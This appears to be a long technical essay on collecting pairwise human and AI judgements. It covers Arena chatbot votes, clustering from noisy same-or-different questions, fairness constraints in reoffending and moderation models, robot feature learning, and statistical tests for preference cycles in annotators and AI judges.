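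These figures leave out ties. Counting each tie as half a win, as Arena does, reduces the first set of multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. This is because people call more ties between related chatbots (about 44% of votes) than between unrelated ones (35%). The pattern fits the robot experiment, in which people often couldn't tell similar clips apart but were usually right when they chose. In the 2025 votes, similar wording went with more one-sided votes and accounted for almost all of the effect of family, compared with only part of it in the 2024 votes.

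The failure hardly affects chatbot rankings. A corrected model moved no chatbot by more than three places, since about 89% of the votes are between unrelated chatbots. The failure matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. On votes that Bakshi and colleagues held back from the fit, the ordinary scores understated the log-odds between related chatbots by about 9%, which is equivalent to predicting 62% where the truth is 63%. This error is small, but it is an average over all related pairs, most of which have only their company in common. More votes against other chatbots don't remove the error. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate their win rate to within three percentage points.

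Arena shows two responses at a time, so its votes can test only the product rule. To test Luce's axiom, Bakshi and colleagues had AI judges choose among three responses and checked whether a near-copy took votes mainly from its twin. Across all prompts it did, and the odds of the unrelated response over the twin rose by about 10%. Within the same prompt, the rise was only about 3%, which could be due to chance. The 10% rise may be partly because related chatbots do well and badly on the same prompts.

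That distinction matters for reward models, which score a response to a particular prompt rather than a chatbot's average performance. Their training pairs often consist of two responses from the same model, which are near-copies in the relevant sense. If people judge such pairs more decisively, a reward model trained on them will exaggerate the gaps between responses from the same model relative to gaps between responses from different models, and reinforcement learning will magnify this error. The evidence for this is thin so far. In a 2020 set of human judgements about summaries, the multiplier for pairs from the same model was 1.17, but the effect was not clear in the training portion of the data alone.

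## Turning same-or-different judgements into groups and training constraints

Developers use same-or-different judgements to sort items into groups or to train a model directly on the pairs. The judgements don't rank the items, so there are no scores to fit. Grouping is easier to analyse than direct training because, if every answer is correct, one can calculate exactly how many questions it takes.

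### Counting the questions

Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs of ten people, 100 of each. They form 499,500 pairs, but an annotator needs to judge very few of them because the rest can be inferred. If photographs A and B show the same person, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. Connecting all the photographs of one person therefore takes 99 "same" answers, which determine all 4,950 pairs within that group. One "different" answer between two groups determines all 10,000 pairs between them. So 990 "same" answers and 45 "different" ones are enough to determine every pair.

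Only someone who already knew the groups could pick those 1,035 questions. (They are a cheap way to check a grouping that a program has proposed.) To find the groups from scratch, the annotator can take one photograph as a representative and compare the other 999 with it. The matches form a group. The annotator then picks a new representative from the 900 that are left, compares the other 899 with it, and so on. After nine groups, the last 100 photographs must be the tenth person, which gives

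$$999+899+799+\dots+199=5{,}391 \text{ questions.}$$

If the developer didn't know there were ten people, the annotator would need another 99 questions to check the last group. Better-chosen questions could reduce the number of questions by at most about 40%, because specifying the grouping takes about 3,260 bits and a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit.

An annotator who recognised the ten people could name the person in each photograph, which would take 1,000 answers. An annotator who recognised nobody could also do it in about 1,000 answers, by clicking on the match in a side-by-side display with one photograph of each person. So direct labels are more efficient when there are only a few groups and annotators can tell which one an item belongs to.

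Same-or-different questions are useful when nobody can list the groups in advance. Mazumdar and Saha (2017), in *Clustering with Noisy Queries*, give the example of entity resolution, which means finding all the database records that refer to the same person or thing. The number of people is unknown and may be in the thousands, but an annotator can judge whether two records describe the same person. The questions also suit groups that are hard to define, such as applicants who deserve the same treatment.

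But finding many small groups is expensive. If the 1,000 items were records of 500 people, with two records each, comparing each record with group representatives would take 250,000 questions, about half of all the pairs. A developer would want a program to rule out most of these pairs before paying people to judge the rest.

The counts also assume that the developer can choose each question after seeing the previous answers, which is hard when a company delivers labels in weekly batches. Mazumdar and Saha show how many questions are needed if the whole list is written beforehand. With two groups, a fixed list needs no extra questions, because comparing every item with one fixed item is enough to group them all. For 1,000 items, that takes 999 questions. With three or more groups, a fixed list needs more than about $n^2/4r$ questions, where $n$ is the number of items and $r$ is the size of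 the smallest group. If the smallest of the groups has five members, that is 50,000 questions for the same 1,000 items. Any shorter list leaves some ten items that are never compared with each other, and those ten could be two groups of five that the answers would not separate.

### One wrong answer can merge two groups

Chaining reduces the number of questions but spreads mistakes. If an annotator wrongly says "same" about a photograph of Maria and one of Anna, and the developer treats the answer as a must-link constraint, all 200 photographs end up in one group and 10,000 pairs are wrongly labelled "same".

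Collecting more answers makes this worse. Suppose annotators judge 50,000 random pairs, which is usually enough to connect each person's photographs. About 45,000 of these show different people. If the annotators wrongly say "same" for one in 1,000 of them, the data contain about 45 false links. If those links fall at random, they will almost certainly join all ten groups into one, which can take as few as nine links.

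Comparing items only with representatives limits the effect of wrong answers, because a photograph that isn't a representative never links two others. At a 1% error rate, about 54 of the 5,391 answers would be wrong, and about one photograph in twenty would be misplaced. This is much better than a single giant group, but the developer cannot find the misplaced photographs, because each one's place depends on very few answers.

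If the developer collects more answers than necessary, errors can show up as contradictions. When one "same" answer links Maria's photographs to Anna's and 30 "different" answers separate them, the "same" answer is probably the mistake. Correlation clustering uses this by looking for the grouping that contradicts the fewest answers. A grouping contradicts an answer if it puts two items judged "different" in one group or two items judged "same" in separate groups. The developer doesn't have to specify the number of groups.

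There is a statistical reason for counting contradictions. If every answer is wrong independently with probability $p$, a grouping that contradicts $d$ of the $m$ answers gives the data a probability of

$$p^{\,d}(1-p)^{m-d}.$$

With $p=0.1$, each additional contradiction makes the data nine times less probable. The grouping with the fewest contradictions therefore makes the data most probable, as Mazumdar and Saha point out.

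This treats the two kinds of error as equally likely. If annotators wrongly say "same" for 1% of pairs that differ and wrongly say "different" for 20% of pairs that match, a "same" answer multiplies the odds that two items belong together by 80, while a "different" answer multiplies the odds that they don't by only about five. Evidence is added up on a logarithmic scale, so the penalty for contradicting a "same" answer should then be about 2.7 times the penalty for contradicting a "different" one.

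### Correlation clustering on five items

Finding the best grouping is hard because there are so many to try. Five items can be grouped in 52 ways, and 20 items in more than 50 trillion. Correlation clustering is NP-hard, and no known method for NP-hard problems is both fast and always exact, so developers use approximations.

The pivot algorithm is a simple way to turn same-or-different judgements into groups. It picks an item at random as the pivot, groups it with every remaining item that the annotator called the same as the pivot, sets that group aside, and repeats with what is left.

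Suppose that A, B and C are photographs of Maria, and D and E are photographs of Anna. An annotator judges all ten pairs and makes one mistake, saying that C and D show the same person. The "same" answers are therefore A–B, A–C, B–C, D–E and the false C–D. Chaining puts all five photographs in one group and contradicts five "different" answers. The pivot algorithm's result depends on where it starts:

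| First pivot | Groups | Answers contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or E | {A, B, C} and {D, E} | 1 |
| C | {A, B, C, D} and {E} | 3 |
| D | {C, D, E} and {A, B} | 3 |

Every grouping contradicts at least one answer, because C–D and D–E are "same" while C–E is "different". Three of the five starting points give the correct groups, and the average across all five is 1.8 contradictions. The algorithm goes wrong when it starts with a photograph from the mistaken pair. Since a run takes almost no time, the developer can repeat it with different pivots and keep the grouping with the fewest contradictions.

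The pivot has the same role as the representative in the counting example, and a single run needs only the comparisons with the pivot. If the algorithm starts with A, for instance, it uses five of the ten answers. The developer needs the other five to tell a good run from a bad one.

(All of this assumes that contradictions come from mistakes. Sometimes "same" fails to chain even though every answer is right, as with the three rents in the first section, and the next section deals with that.)

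### How many questions an unreliable annotator needs

In Mazumdar and Saha's model, the answer for each pair is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the other pairs, and asking about the same pair again always returns the same answer. Mistakes therefore can't be corrected by asking about each pair several times and taking the majority.

People do change their minds, but the assumption is meant for errors that the pair itself causes. If two different people look nearly identical in a pair of photographs, most annotators will make the same mistake. Mazumdar and Saha report that majority voting sometimes increased the errors on several real data sets with answers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. The model also applies when a developer has already taken a majority vote on each pair and has to work with the result.

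The developer can then check an answer only by asking about a different pair. To check whether photograph X shows Maria, the annotator compares it with 15 photographs of her instead of one. With a 20% error rate, the majority of those 15 answers is wrong only about 0.4% of the time. Doing this for all ten people takes 150 questions per photograph, or about 150,000 in total, compared with 5,391 when every answer was right. Even then, the majority would be wrong about at least one of the ten people for about 4% of photographs. To get every item right, the number of comparisons per group has to grow with the logarithm of the number of items.

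This leaves the problem of finding the first photographs of Maria. Mazumdar and Saha's algorithm takes a small set of items, collects a judgement on every pair, and looks for the subset in which "same" answers most outnumber "different" ones. If that subset is large enough, it is almost certainly part of a real group, and the algorithm decides whether each new item belongs to the group by comparing it with the subset's members and taking a majority vote. Otherwise, the algorithm adds more items to the set and tries again.

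For $n$ items in $k$ groups, this takes on the order of $nk\log n/(1-2p)^2$ questions. They also prove that no method can do with fewer than about $nk/(1-2p)^2$ when the error rate is close to one half. Xia and Huang (2022), in *Optimal Clustering with Noisy Queries via Multi-Armed Bandit*, closed most of the gap between these two figures. Their method needs on the order of

$$\frac{n\,(k+\log n)}{(1-2p)^2}$$

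questions, plus a term that hardly grows with $n$, and they prove that the main term can't be improved.

A bandit algorithm saves questions by not testing every item equally against every group. It treats the groups like slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), among which a gambler has to find the one that pays best. For each item, it soon stops asking about groups that give mostly "different" answers. It then guesses a group, with at least a three-quarters chance of being right, and checks that guess carefully. Items that fail the check go into another round. Each round leaves at most half as many items as the one before, so all the rounds together need no more than about twice as many questions as the first.

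Because the formula divides by $(1-2p)^2$, the number of questions needed is multiplied by 1.6 when the error rate $p$ is 10%, by 2.8 at 20%, by 6.3 at 30% and by 25 at 40%. An instruction that reduces errors from 40% to 30% therefore cuts the number of questions by three-quarters.

The bounds are much less useful for planning a real project. With 1,000 items and a 20% error rate, the constants in Mazumdar and Saha's proof guarantee recovery only of groups with more than about 1,800 members, which is more than the whole collection. Their first algorithm is also too slow for large problems, and their faster version needs more questions. Xia and Huang's extra term includes $k^8$, which is 100 million for ten groups. A real project may well do better than these guarantees.

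When groups are very small, asking about more pairs may not help to identify the right grouping. Suppose the developer knows only that either X is alone and Y belongs with Z, or Z is alone and Y belongs with X. Only the answers about X–Y and Y–Z help to distinguish these two groupings. If each answer is wrong 20% of the time and repeating a question doesn't help, the developer will choose the wrong grouping 20% of the time, however many other pairs the annotator judges.

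The model's least realistic assumption may be that errors are independent across pairs. If photograph X is blurred, an annotator may misjudge most of its pairs for the same reason, so comparing it with 15 photographs of Maria can repeat the same mistake 15 times.

### Training a model directly on pairs

Grouping applies only to the items in the collection. A developer who wants a model that handles new items can train it directly on the pairs, without forming groups first.

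In contrastive learning, the model turns each item into a list of numbers, which is a position in space. Training moves items that the annotator called the same closer together and moves the others apart. If $z_i$ is the position of item $i$, a common version minimises

$$\sum_{\text{same}}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\sum_{\text{different}}\max\big(0,\;m-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert\big)^2,$$

where $m$ is a margin. With $m=2$, a "same" pair at distance 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, and a "different" pair at the same distance adds 2.25. Once a "different" pair is at least 2 apart, it adds nothing and training leaves it alone. A false "same" therefore pulls two items towards each other without fusing their groups, because correct answers about other pairs pull the other way.

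Without "different" pairs, the model could reach a perfect total by putting every item in the same place. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* uses only links between people who deserve equal treatment, so its method adds a mathematical condition that prevents everyone from being placed at the same point.

It also suggests how to get such links when people are hard to compare directly. For example, researchers in machine learning collect more citations than equally good researchers in programming languages. Experts can rank the people within each field, and the developer can then link the top tenth of one with the top tenth of the other. This assumes that the two fields are equally strong at every level. In a simulated test on university admissions, where one group's scores had been inflated, answers to 5,538 same-or-different questions about 600 applicants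 led to better predictions of who would graduate than the original data did. A program gave the answers, judging each applicant by the standard of their own group, so the test shows how much good answers can help but not whether admissions staff would give them.

Training on pairs can also produce an ordinary classifier. Suppose that a classifier sorts items into two classes and gets a share $e$ of them wrong. If the developer uses it to predict whether random pairs are the same or different, it gets a pair wrong when it misclassifies exactly one of the two items, since two mistakes cancel out. The share of wrong pairs is

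$$2e(1-e).$$

A classifier that is wrong on 10% of items is therefore wrong on 18% of pairs. So is one that is wrong on 90% of items, because it is the first classifier with its labels swapped. Minimising errors on pairs leads either to the best available classifier or to its label-swapped version, and both draw the boundary between the classes in the same place. A few ordinary labels can be enough to choose between them. If the better version is wrong on 10% of items, a majority vote over three labelled items picks the wrong version less than 3% of the time.

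Random mistakes by annotators don't change which boundary is best. If they get a share $q$ of pairs wrong, the classifier disagrees with them on $q+(1-2q)\cdot 2e(1-e)$ of pairs. The same classifier minimises this share as long as $q$ is below one half, but the developer needs more pairs to find it. The argument also depends on drawing the pairs at random. If annotators see only pairs that look alike, the classifier's mistakes on the two items are no longer independent and the formula fails.

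### Equal treatment in predictions of reoffending

A developer can also use same-or-different judgements to oversee a model that learns its main task from other data. Jung and colleagues do this with the four-answer questionnaire described in the first section. Training solves this problem:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad &\text{the error rate}\\ \text{subject to}\quad & P(i)-P(j)\le\gamma+\alpha_{ij}\ \text{ for every ordered pair},\\ &\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\le\eta,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

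Here $P(i)$ is the chance that the model approves person $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the share of the panel who said that $j$ should do at least as well as $i$, and $|A|$ is the number of ordered pairs that the panel saw. Two settings, $\gamma$ and $\eta$, relax the constraints. The slack $\gamma$ is the largest gap that a pair may have without counting as unfair. Any gap beyond $\gamma$ is the excess $\alpha_{ij}$, and $\eta$ limits the average excess.

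In the earlier example, Alice had a chance of 0.8, Bob had 0.5 and the slack was 0.1, which left an excess of 0.2. If 60% of the panel said that Bob should do at least as well as Alice, the excess is weighted by 0.6 to give 0.12. Averaged over ten ordered pairs with no other violations, this is 0.012, which is acceptable if $\eta$ is 0.02. With $\eta$ at zero, training has to satisfy every constraint to within the slack. A larger $\eta$ allows it to violate a few constraints that would greatly reduce accuracy, and it will tend to violate those that few people asked for.

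The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the classifier that minimises errors plus a penalty for each violated pair, and then raises the penalties for the pairs that this classifier violates. After many rounds, it returns a random mixture of all the classifiers it found. The questionnaire lets panel members say that two people must get the same decision, but the method equalises only their chances of each decision. If the system draws a classifier separately for each person, two people who each have a 50% chance of a favourable decision will get different decisions half the time.

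Jung and colleagues tested the method with 43 undergraduates on COMPAS data, records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants. The students were shown each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and severity of charge, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. The study offered only two of the four answers: the two people should be treated equally, or they should not. The students produced 1,432 constraints, about 33 per student.

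The researchers then trained a classifier under each student's constraints, with $\eta$ at zero and various amounts of slack. Without constraints, it was wrong about 32% of the time. Meeting some students' constraints added almost no error, while meeting others' pushed the error rate towards 50%. The number of constraints explained only part of this variation. At a slack of 0.3, error rates for students with about 16 constraints each differed by up to nearly eight percentage points.

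The upper end of that range, near 50%, is suspiciously high. In these data, 46% of defendants reoffended within two years, so a classifier that predicts that nobody will reoffend is wrong only 46% of the time. It also satisfies every possible constraint, because it treats everyone alike. An error rate above that suggests that the practical version of the algorithm, which uses a shortcut to find each classifier, didn't always find the best one.

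When Jung and colleagues combined all the constraints and varied $\eta$ instead, the most accurate classifier violated the average constraint by only about 25%. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the conflict with accuracy. If they are right, a panel could discuss only those pairs.

Jung and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The students had no stake in the decisions, and the results come from the same data used to train the classifiers. The researchers prove that, with enough people and pairs, violations on new cases will be close to those on the cases the panel saw, but 1,432 pairs are far too few for their bound to guarantee anything. The study shows that the algorithm can turn people's answers into a working classifier, but not whether a student's 33 constraints make the classifier any fairer, by that student's own standard, to defendants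 the student never saw.

### Which comments deserve the same treatment

*Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* handles unseen cases by training a second model to predict the human answers. The task was content moderation, and the question was whether a moderator who deletes a comment about one group of people should also delete the same comment about another group.

The researchers took real online comments and changed the group each one mentioned by swapping words, using a trained rewriting model, or asking GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Together, these methods produced 100,000 candidate pairs. In many pairs, the two comments should clearly be treated the same, but other pairs are less obvious. For example, a comment that teases "you boys" about fishing on holiday can sound friendly, but the same sentence with "you Hindus" can sound like mockery.

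Annotators chose from four answer options similar to those Jung and colleagues used. They predicted what the average American would think instead of giving their own view, though the answers were almost the same in a separate test that asked for both. Over six rounds, the researchers sent them the pairs for which the second model's predictions were least certain, and collected 5,490 labelled pairs. Annotators earned $0.83 for each set of 11 questions, one of which was an attention check, so total pay was about $450.

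They then tested the model on 500 other pairs, using the majority of five annotators as the right answer. It reached a balanced accuracy of 66.7%, which is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of pair:

| | Share of the 500 pairs | Model agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Should be treated alike | 78.8% | 86.8% |
| May be treated differently | 21.2% | 46.6% |

The model's plain accuracy was 78.3%, slightly below the 78.8% it would have got by always answering "alike". Always answering "alike" would find no exceptions, so its balanced accuracy is only 50%. The model found nearly half the exceptions, but only about half of the roughly 100 pairs it flagged were real exceptions.

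Unreliable labels are part of the reason. Each training pair had only one answer. The researchers took the 500 pairs the model was least sure of, among those that both it and the annotator had called "alike", and collected two more answers for each. The majority answer changed to "may be treated differently" on 47% of them. Retraining on the corrected labels raised the share of exceptions that the model found at its normal threshold from 15% to 29%. (The 46.6% in the table comes from a much more aggressive threshold.) Asking three people about the doubtful pairs from the start would have been better, and the labels would have cost a few hundred dollars.

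The researchers then used the pairs to train a toxicity classifier, penalizing it for giving different scores to two comments that deserved the same treatment. Without the penalty, the classifier gave the same verdict to both comments in 82.1% of the pairs that people wanted treated alike. Training with the penalty on all the generated pairs raised this to 96.5% but lowered the classifier's balanced accuracy at detecting toxic comments from 88.2% to 85.9%.

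That gain required no human answers, since the programs had generated the pairs. When the researchers removed the pairs that the second model classified as exceptions, consistency was 97.4%, too close to 96.5% to count as an improvement. Nearly four-fifths of the generated pairs were valid, so there was little to remove. Human answers should help more when more of the proposed pairs are invalid. To test this, the researchers added 10,000 pairs that matched a toxic comment with a harmless one. Filtering then raised the average balanced accuracy from 71.1% to 79.3%, but the runs without filtering varied so much (plus or minus 17 points) that the size of the gain is very uncertain.

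### Teaching a robot what matters before what is better

People who disagree about what a robot should do may still notice the same things about its movements. One person wants the robot to carry a mug close to the table so that the mug won't break if it falls, while another wants the mug high up. Both care about the mug's height but not about the exact angle of the robot's elbow. If the robot first learns which features matter, it should need fewer preference comparisons to learn what each person wants.

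Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, teach these features through similarity. A person watches three movements and picks the two that are most alike, a format that avoids having to decide how similar is similar enough. Call the chosen two $a$ and $b$ and the odd one out $c$, and let $d$ be the squared distance between two movements in the robot's representation. Training minimises

$$\max\big(0,\,d(a,b)-d(a,c)+m\big)+\max\big(0,\,d(a,b)-d(b,c)+m\big).$$

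Suppose the margin $m$ is 1, $d(a,b)=1$, $d(a,c)=3$ and $d(b,c)=1.5$. The first part is zero because $c$ is already far enough from $a$. The second part is 0.5, so training moves $b$ away from $c$ and closer to $a$. Afterwards, the developer freezes the representation and trains a small Bradley–Terry reward model on top of it for each person or task.

In simulations, a program answered the questions using four features. The robot had to work out those features from the 2,037 numbers that described each movement of its simulated arm. The method did no better than the alternatives after 100 questions, but after 1,000 it predicted preferences on new tasks better than all of them, including representations trained on 1,000 preference comparisons. Those representations often did worse than an untrained network with random settings. Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference comparisons taught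 the robot features that happened to go with the preferred movements in the training data, and that such a bias is worse than having no bias.

Ten people then took part in a user study with two features, the height above the table and the distance from a laptop. Each answered 100 similarity questions, and the researchers trained one shared representation on all 1,000 answers. Each person also made 100 preference comparisons for a given scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen, which meant the robot should keep the mug high. The shared representation was about twice as good as a random one at predicting the two features and led to more accurate reward models. It worked almost equally well for a person whose similarity answers were left out of its training, so a developer could collect similarity answers once and reuse them for new customers.

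The reward models showed a statistically significant improvement, but it was much smaller than in the simulations. Some participants judged similarity differently depending on their viewing angle. Others didn't know how to judge two movements that matched in height but differed in their distance from the laptop. The researchers had also told everyone which two features mattered, so the study shows that a robot can recover features people have just been told about, which is easier than discovering the ones they care about at home.

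### Larger models and AI judges

All three experiments used small models. Jung and colleagues trained linear classifiers, Bobu and colleagues trained two-layer networks, and the toxicity classifier was based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The researchers used GPT-3 to generate some of the comments but not to judge them. The results are therefore weak evidence about how same-or-different judgements would affect a modern chatbot.

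Equal treatment is harder to enforce in a chatbot than in a moderation system because a chatbot has no single output to equalise. A moderation system treats two comments alike if it deletes both or keeps both. But if two users of different nationalities describe the same visa problem, the chatbot may rightly respond differently because different laws apply to them. To enforce equal treatment, the developer would need to know whether the two prompts deserve the same treatment and whether the two responses provide it. The easiest place to start is a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the chatbot refuses a request.

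The 150,000 answers in the photograph example would cost under $1,500 from AI judges, at Lambert's price of less than a cent per label, and more than $12,000 at the rate the toxicity study paid. An AI judge is also likely to make the same mistake each time it is asked the same question, so it fits Mazumdar and Saha's assumption about repeated questions better than most people do.

The judge fits the assumption of independent errors much less well. If it can't tell Maria from her sister, it may answer "same" on most of the 10,000 pairs between them, and comparing each photograph with 15 others only repeats the error. Correlation clustering can't detect the mistake because the wrong answers are consistent with each other. People can catch it with few answers. Ten groups form 45 pairs, so checking five pairs of photographs for each pair of groups takes 225 answers. If the judge has already merged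 the sisters, those checks won't reveal it, so the annotator should also compare some photographs within each group, starting with those that lie furthest apart.

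## Testing for cycles and choosing what to do about them

As the flat-hunting example showed, preferences can form cycles, and a person can judge A the same as B and B the same as C, but not A the same as C. Even careful answers can produce both patterns, though developers tend to treat them as mistakes. When the patterns come from careful answers, paying for more answers won't remove them.

### Four causes

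Some cycles are caused by slips. If someone ranks A above B and B above C but clicks C by mistake when comparing A with C, their answers form a cycle. It will usually disappear if they answer again.

Other cycles arise when one person judges different pairs by different features. The psychologist Amos Tversky demonstrated this in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) with a series of gambles, each with slightly better odds and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Some people chose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, because the odds looked much the same, but chose between the two ends of the series by the odds. Similarly, an annotator might pick the friendlier of two responses when they seem about equally accurate, but the more accurate one when the difference in accuracy is obvious. If these choices form a cycle, asking the annotator again produces the same cycle.

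The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority voting can create a cycle even if no voter's own preferences contain one. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Finally, small differences can go unnoticed one at a time but add up. R. Duncan Luce, whose 1959 axiom lies behind the Bradley–Terry model, described this in 1956 with a long row of coffee cups, each slightly sweeter than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, but anyone can tell the first cup from the last. In Luce's account, a person prefers $x$ to $y$ only if

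$$u(x)-u(y)>\delta,$$

where $u$ is how much they like an item and $\delta$ is the smallest difference they notice. Under this rule preferences never cycle, because the preferred item always has the higher $u$. Only sameness fails to chain. A forced choice can still turn it into a cycle. If an annotator guesses on A–B and B–C but clearly prefers C to A, the guesses complete a cycle a quarter of the time. A tie option prevents this.

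| Cause | Does the pattern survive if people answer again? | Does it appear in one person's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Usually not | Yes, by accident |
| Different features in different pairs | Yes | Yes |
| Voting among consistent people | Yes | No |
| Differences too small to notice | Yes, as "same" answers that don't chain | Yes |

### How many cycles chance produces

Suppose that an annotator ranks A above B above C and gets each pair wrong independently with probability $e$. Their answers form a cycle if only A–C is wrong, or if A–B and B–C are wrong and A–C is right. The chance of this is

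$$e(1-e)^2+e^2(1-e)=e(1-e).$$

With a 10% error rate, 9% of triples are cyclic, and with random choices 25% are. In the small retest described earlier, people repeated their choices 68% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of about 20%. At that rate, someone with a consistent ranking in mind would still produce cycles in 16% of triples.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts some cycles in individual answers. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C 84% of the time, and three answers, one for each pair, will form a cycle about 15% of the time. Finding a cycle in a data set therefore means little. Twenty responses form 1,140 triples, and an annotator who judged every pair with a 1% error rate would produce about 11 cycles.

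### Weak and strong transitivity

To find out whether cycles go beyond chance, a developer has to look at the probabilities behind the answers. Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$, and suppose that $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity requires

$$p_{ik}\ge \tfrac12,$$

and strong stochastic transitivity requires

$$p_{ik}\ge\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk}).$$

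If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time, the weak condition holds but the strong one fails. A developer can rank these items correctly but can't find scores that fit all three percentages. The probabilities predicted by the Bradley–Terry model satisfy both conditions.

Most tests assume that transitivity holds and look for evidence against it. With few answers they will find none, which doesn't show that the data are transitive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) presents a test that instead assumes weak transitivity fails. The data must make that assumption implausible before a developer may conclude that weak transitivity holds.

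For each pair with $n$ comparisons, the test measures how far an observed share $x$ is from an even split:

$$D(x)=2n\big[x\ln(2x)+(1-x)\ln(2-2x)\big].$$

Suppose that 100 people compare each pair, and A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 70% of the time. If the truth is the cycle A over B over C over A, only the A–C majority is a fluke, and $D(0.7)$ is 16.5. If the truth is the opposite cycle, the A–B and B–C majorities are both flukes, and $D(0.6)$ is 4.03 for each, or 8.1 in total. The test statistic is the smaller figure, 8.1, which is above the cut-off of 4.23 for a 5% risk of error, so the developer can conclude that the order is A, B, C. With 50 people per pair, the statistic would be 4.03, slightly below the cut-off.

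With more items, the test uses the smallest figure from any triple. Toyoda proves that the cut-off stays the same however many items there are, provided each pair has many comparisons. In simulations, the error rate stayed near 5% in the hardest case, where two pairs were exactly even. An earlier test from 2021 had an error rate well above 5% in that case, though it was generally better at confirming transitivity when every majority was only 55%.

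The test needs the same number of independent comparisons for every pair. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, so collecting 100 comparisons of each pair would cost $4,500 at a dollar per comparison. Ordinary preference data have only two responses per prompt, so they contain no triples to test.

### A cycle that consistent voters can't produce

Suppose people vote on three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. A beats B with 60% of the votes, B beats C with 80%, and C beats A with 70%.

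Condorcet's explanation can't fully account for these figures. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so if everyone is consistent, the three shares add up to at most 200%. Here they add up to 210%. Random error doesn't explain the excess, because it pulls every share towards 50%. If the same population voted on each pair, at least 10% of people must have given cyclic answers for some other reason, such as using different features in different pairs.

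This check is easy to run on any cycle, but it needs a lot of votes. With 100 votes on each pair, the sum has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a sum of 210% could be due to chance. With about 250 votes per pair, 210% would be two standard errors above the limit.

### When sameness doesn't chain

Luce's thresholds need a different check. If the items differ along one scale and people notice any difference above a fixed size, no item can seem the same as three others that all seem different from one another. The three would have to lie within one threshold of that item on either side, but three items that are each more than one threshold from the others span more than two thresholds. For example, if rents of £900 and £1,000 seem different from each other but the same as £950, any other rent that seems the same as £950 must also seem the same as £900 or £1,000. If annotators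 report an item that matches three mutually different ones, they have made a mistake or are judging on more than one scale.

If the answers pass this check, the developer shouldn't chain them into groups. It is better to give each item a position and require only that "same" pairs lie within the threshold. The contrastive training from the last section needs a small change for this, because it pulls "same" pairs all the way together. With a margin of 2, it would place the three rents 0.67 apart. The two "same" pairs would still pull inwards, and the "different" pair would still be too close. Replacing the penalty on "same" pairs with

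$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert z_i-z_j\rVert-\delta\big)^2$$

and setting $\delta=1$ lets the rents sit at 0, 1 and 2, which satisfies all three answers. If the developer needs groups anyway, for example to sort flats into price bands, the boundaries have to come from the purpose of the groups, because the annotators' answers don't contain any.

### Cycles in AI judges' answers

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had AI judges compare long answers to questions that call for an explanation. They found cycles in 4.7% of triples for GPT-4o (released in 2024), 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (both released in 2025). They had each judge make every comparison three times and took the majority choice, so one-off slips are unlikely to explain much of the cycling.

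If these are shares of all triples, they correspond to error rates of about 5%, 14% and 19%. But Jahan and colleagues class some triples as untestable, for instance when B beats both A and C. If they left out every triple in which B won or lost both its comparisons, coin flips would make 50% of the remaining triples cyclic, rather than 25% of all triples, and the error rates would be about 2%, 5% and 6%.

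A judge can have a low cycle rate and still be inaccurate. GPT-4o agreed with the human preferences in the same study only 69% of the time. If it shared the human ranking and its disagreements were random, about 21% of triples would be cyclic. Its choices seem instead to follow a fairly consistent ranking that differs from the human one.

Position bias alone can create cycles. A judge that always picks the response it reads first will choose A from A–B, B from B–C and C from C–A. If the last pair appears as A–C, the same judge's choices look transitive. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, accuracy fell by about two percentage points for Gemini and Llama, which had the most cycles, and rose by half a point for GPT-4o. Three judges are too few to establish a link between position bias and cycles, but a developer should show every pair in both orders before looking for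 other causes.

Cycles matter because many evaluations save money by comparing each model with a single baseline. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) cites evidence that AI judges' rankings then depend on which baseline the evaluator chose. In the three-response example, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 30% of the time, so B looks better than A when C is the baseline. With A as the baseline, C looks better than B, and with B as the baseline, A looks better than C. Each ranking contradicts the direct vote between the two responses it ranks.

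Chawla and colleagues also tested whether any single ranking with random error could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people in danger from a driverless car, populations of American cities, and half-lives of radioactive isotopes. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters as labels.

Nearly all the results violated strong transitivity by more than chance allows, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. The median shortfall beyond chance ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the driverless-car dilemmas. A violation of strong transitivity needn't be a cycle or mean that a model has several rankings. The Arena votes on near-copies also violate strong transitivity, because people judge related chatbots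 more decisively.

### Several rankings behind one set of choices

The explanation that Chawla and colleagues propose is that a model's answers mix several consistent rankings, like votes from different people. They fitted a mixture model, in which each answer comes from ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$:

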